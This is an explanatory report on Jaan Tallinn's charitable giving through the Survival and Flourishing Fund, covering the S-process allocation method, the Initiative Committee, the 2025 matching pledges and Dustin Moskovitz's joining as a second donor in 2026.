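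The main evaluation uses marginal utility, the good done by one more dollar. For each applicant, an evaluator sets the value of the first dollar, the funding level beyond which more money would do no good, and, optionally, the shape of the curve between them. Only the relative values of dollars matter, so doubling all of an evaluator's values would not change the result.

Suppose there is one evaluator and two applicants, and both curves are straight lines. The evaluator values applicant A's first dollar at 1 and thinks A could use up to $100,000. The evaluator values applicant B's first dollar at 0.6 and thinks B could use up to $120,000. After A has received x dollars and B has received y dollars, the next dollar is worth:

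- at A, 1 − x/100,000
- at B, 0.6 − y/200,000

The software gives each dollar to the applicant whose next dollar has the higher value. The first $40,000 goes to A, whose next dollar is then worth 0.6, the same as B's first. After that, B receives two dollars for every one A receives, because the value of A's next dollar falls twice as fast.

| Budget | Applicant A | Applicant B | Value of the next dollar |
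|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 | 0.6 |
| $100,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | 0.4 |
| $220,000 | $100,000 | $120,000 | 0 |

With $100,000 to spend, this split does about a quarter more good by the evaluator's own numbers than giving everything to A, the favourite.

A real round has several evaluators, and Tallinn draws a curve for each of them too, showing how much he values letting that person direct another dollar. The simulation allocates money in small steps. At each step, it picks the evaluator whose next dollar Tallinn values most, then gives the money to the applicant for whom that evaluator values another dollar most. An applicant can therefore do well with strong support from a minority of evaluators. For example, of the $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI in 2025, $1,561,000 came from the three evaluators on the Freedom Track, a panel with its own share of the budget. The six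 on the Main Track contributed $46,000, and the three on the Fairness Track contributed nothing.

SFF softens this a little with a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator that uses the average of everyone's curves. It accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in 2024, so individual evaluators still decided where most of the money went.

Besides setting the evaluators' curves, Tallinn could adjust the final amounts in both 2024 and 2025, though SFF did not publish how much he changed them. He then pays the charity or the project's sponsoring charity. Most speculation grants come from SFF's donor-advised fund, which Tallinn funds.

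### Why the S-process could not handle everything

Tallinn did not explain his April 2022 remark that the S-process alone could not handle his giving if ether's price held, but the two-applicant example suggests one reason. If the budget is above $220,000, the evaluator in that example sees no use for the extra money. Spending it would require either finding more applicants, which would give evaluators more to read, or lowering the standard.

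At an ether price above $3,000, Tallinn would have owed $60 million or more for 2022, over three times his grants in SFF's 2021 rounds.

The limit had gone by 2025, when the evaluators found more uses for money than Tallinn was funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommended these additional opportunities to other donors. Tallinn described SFF's funds as "getting ridiculously contested". The 2026 main round came to $63.64 million, slightly more than the sum that had looked unmanageable four years earlier, although the money came from two donors.

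Tallinn also gave in other ways, most importantly through the Initiative Committee, which looks for its own grants and does not take applications. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, its discussions include Tallinn, the SFF advisers Andrew Critch and Eric Rogstad, and between two and five anonymous people who vote on each grant. Its 28 grants in 2024 totaled $16.6 million. The largest was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, for work on safe AI. The committee also gave $1 million to the foundation behind the messaging app Signal and $200,000 to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz as an unconditional gift. Because a committee can grant $4 million in one decision, it can give large sums much more easily than a round with dozens of applicants.

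Outside SFF, Tallinn gave directly to some organisations and supported other funds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists him as a backer of a research fund of more than $10 million, set up in late 2023 with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. His contribution would be regranting.

### How much of his giving went through SFF

The 2024 S-process round, at $19.86 million, covers only 39% of the $51 million Tallinn reported for that year. SFF's grant table accounts for about three-fifths of what is left:

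| Part of the 2024 total | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main S-process round | $19.9 million | 39% |
| Round for "FlexHEGs", hardware for controlling how AI chips are used | $2.7 million | 5% |
| Initiative Committee | $16.6 million | 33% |
| Not in SFF's table | $11.8 million | 23% |

SFF therefore handled about three-quarters of Tallinn's giving in 2024. About 44% of his total giving that year went through the S-process and its independent evaluators. That figure excludes grants made through the Initiative Committee, because Tallinn takes part in its discussions himself.

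These shares assume that he paid each grant in the year of its round, which is doubtful at both ends of 2024. When SFF announced the results of the main round, $15.0 million of it was still unpaid. He may also have waited until early 2024 to pay some of the $9.6 million he owed from the second round of 2023. If he paid all of the $15.0 million in 2025 and all of the $9.6 million in 2023, SFF's share of the $51 million would be 47%. If he paid both in 2024, it would be 96%. Neither extreme is likely, but the figure for a single year is unreliable.

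The table lists $109.1 million from Tallinn for 2020 to 2024, or 76% of what he reported. The yearly share ranges from 68% in 2023 to 84% in 2020 and 2021, but the five-year share is more reliable because a late payment usually just moves from one pledge year to the next.

SFF's own yearly totals support this. Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund* preserves a February 2026 copy of the SFF home page, where the totals for all donors add up to $115 million for the same five years. Tallinn's $109.1 million would be 95% of that. The copy also shows that a grant's year can depend on how it is counted. The home page gives $16 million for 2022, although the table has $18.2 million from Tallinn alone in that year's rounds, and the home page's figure for 2023 is almost $2 million higher than the table's. SFF probably counted some grants from the late 2022 round in 2023.

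### The 2025 round and its matching pledges

Tallinn (2025) promised at least $10 million to SFF's 2025 round, which matched the low end of SFF's published estimate of $10 million to $20 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) put the recommended grants at $34.33 million, with all the money coming from Tallinn. Another $0.59 million had gone out in speculation grants that exceeded the evaluators' recommendations.

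About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million was in matching pledges, which were new that year. In a matching pledge, Tallinn promises to match outside donations to an organisation at an agreed rate, up to a limit. A typical one went to Modeling Cooperation, a small group that builds software for studying competition in AI. Tallinn would match donations dollar for dollar up to $26,000, but only if the group raised at least $10,000. The full match would have paid for seven months of the team's work. The whole $1,607,000 recommended for MIRI was a matching pledge.

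Applicants could refuse a matching pledge, but those who accepted one got a boost in the S-process calculation, which included the good that the outside money would do. Tallinn called matching an experiment to encourage applicants to raise money more widely. It favours organisations with many supporters, while one with few other donors risks receiving none of the money. Matching also makes Tallinn's giving harder to add up, because an unmatched pledge never becomes an endpoint grant.

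His giving for 2025 is therefore uncertain by millions of dollars. The round would pay out between $25.2 million, if no organisation met its conditions, and $34.9 million, if all of them did. Adding the $4 million or more of endpoint grants that he reported for the first quarter could count some money twice, because some of those may have been speculation grants that SFF also included in the round.

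Most of the money funded work on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AI at about $29 million and protection against biological threats at about $2.5 million. The rest went to causes including fertility, longevity and forecasting. SFF was still a fairly small funder of AI safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest, estimates that SFF moved $35 million in 2025, while Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gave $400 million to AI safety.

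### A second donor in 2026

The $63.64 million that SFF expects to distribute from the 2026 main round is more than twice the top of its estimate, which was $14 million to $28 million. It would be natural to conclude that Tallinn had nearly doubled his giving. He had not. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who is also one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, joined as a second funder, and the rows of the Survival and Flourishing Fund table separate their contributions:

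| | Tallinn, 2025 | Tallinn, 2026 main round | Moskovitz, 2026 main round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grants | $24.6 million | $25.1 million | $29.0 million |
| Matching pledges | $9.7 million | $9.0 million | none |
| Total | $34.3 million | $34.1 million | $29.0 million |

The 2026 rows add up to about $0.5 million less than SFF's total. Speculation grants that exceeded the recommendations may explain the difference, as they did in the two previous years.

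Tallinn's contribution hardly changed, and Moskovitz supplied almost all of the increase. Their shares varied from grant to grant. Lightcone Infrastructure was due $3,011,000 from Moskovitz and $178,000 from Tallinn, plus up to $493,000 in matching money from Tallinn. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was due $775,000 outright and up to $1,426,000 in matching money, all from Tallinn. His largest ordinary grant, $2,732,000, was for a project called Oath Technologies.

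Tallinn's giving for 2026 extends beyond the main round. SFF also announced three themed rounds for the year. Tallinn is one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons, a new fund that uses the S-process but aims to run four quicker rounds a year. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting inspections between leading AI companies. Before a model's release, the company's peers would help look for security risks under outside supervision. He will add up to $5 million more if other donors put in two dollars for each of his.

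### Giving without a minimum

Tallinn does not appear to have made another multi-year pledge. In February 2026, the latest overview on his LessWrong page was still the one for 2024, and he seems not to have posted one for 2025 that spring, when he used to publish them. Since the pledge ended, he has promised dollar amounts for particular rounds or prizes. Recipients know the value of these promises in advance, which they never did under the ether rule, but none extends as far into the future as the pledge did.

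Tallinn no longer owes anything under the old formula, but it offers a rough comparison. His 2025 round would have met the minimum if ether's lowest price that year was $1,746 or less, and his part of the 2026 main round would have met it at a low of $1,705 or less. Without the matching pledges, those prices drop to about $1,260 and $1,255. If ether's low in each year had been $2,100, as in 2024, he would have owed $42 million a year and needed to give at least $7 million of that outside these rounds. He could well have given that much. In 2024, he made $11.8 million of grants that do not appear in SFF's table, and the Initiative Committee gave $16.6 million more. The table has no committee grants for 2025 or 2026, but recent ones may be missing. His SFF rounds alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether his giving has fallen since the pledge ended.

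In the comments under the 2024 results, a reader asked Tallinn whether he had an endgame for his giving, given how soon he expected advanced AI. He replied that he had "no plan" and was quite uncertain about the timing, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, "it's not obvious at all what to spend it on". In 2018 he had treated the possibility that money would stop mattering as a reason to give faster, and he still took it seriously in 2025.
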